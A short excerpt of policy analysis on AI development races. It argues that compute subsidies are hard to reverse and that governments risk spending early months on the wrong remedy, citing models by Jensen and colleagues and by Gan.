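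Subsidies for computing power can do permanent harm, because nobody can make a developer forget what it learned with the extra chips. If the developer has published its model's weights, other people keep the benefit too. A very large subsidy to a single company, the option that looks safest in Jensen and colleagues' model, would be especially hard to reverse. The company's rivals could no longer compete, so a government that later came to distrust the company would have no other leading developer to turn to.

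The most serious mistake may be to spend the early part of a race on a gentle remedy for the wrong cause, even though this looks harmless at the time. In Gan's main example, AI covers only half the distance to the finish in the first 15 of the 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three. These are assumptions, but faster progress towards the end is plausible if AI speeds up its own development. A government that offered free testing for a year, then found that race pressure was the real obstacle, would have six months left to pass a law and bring it into force.
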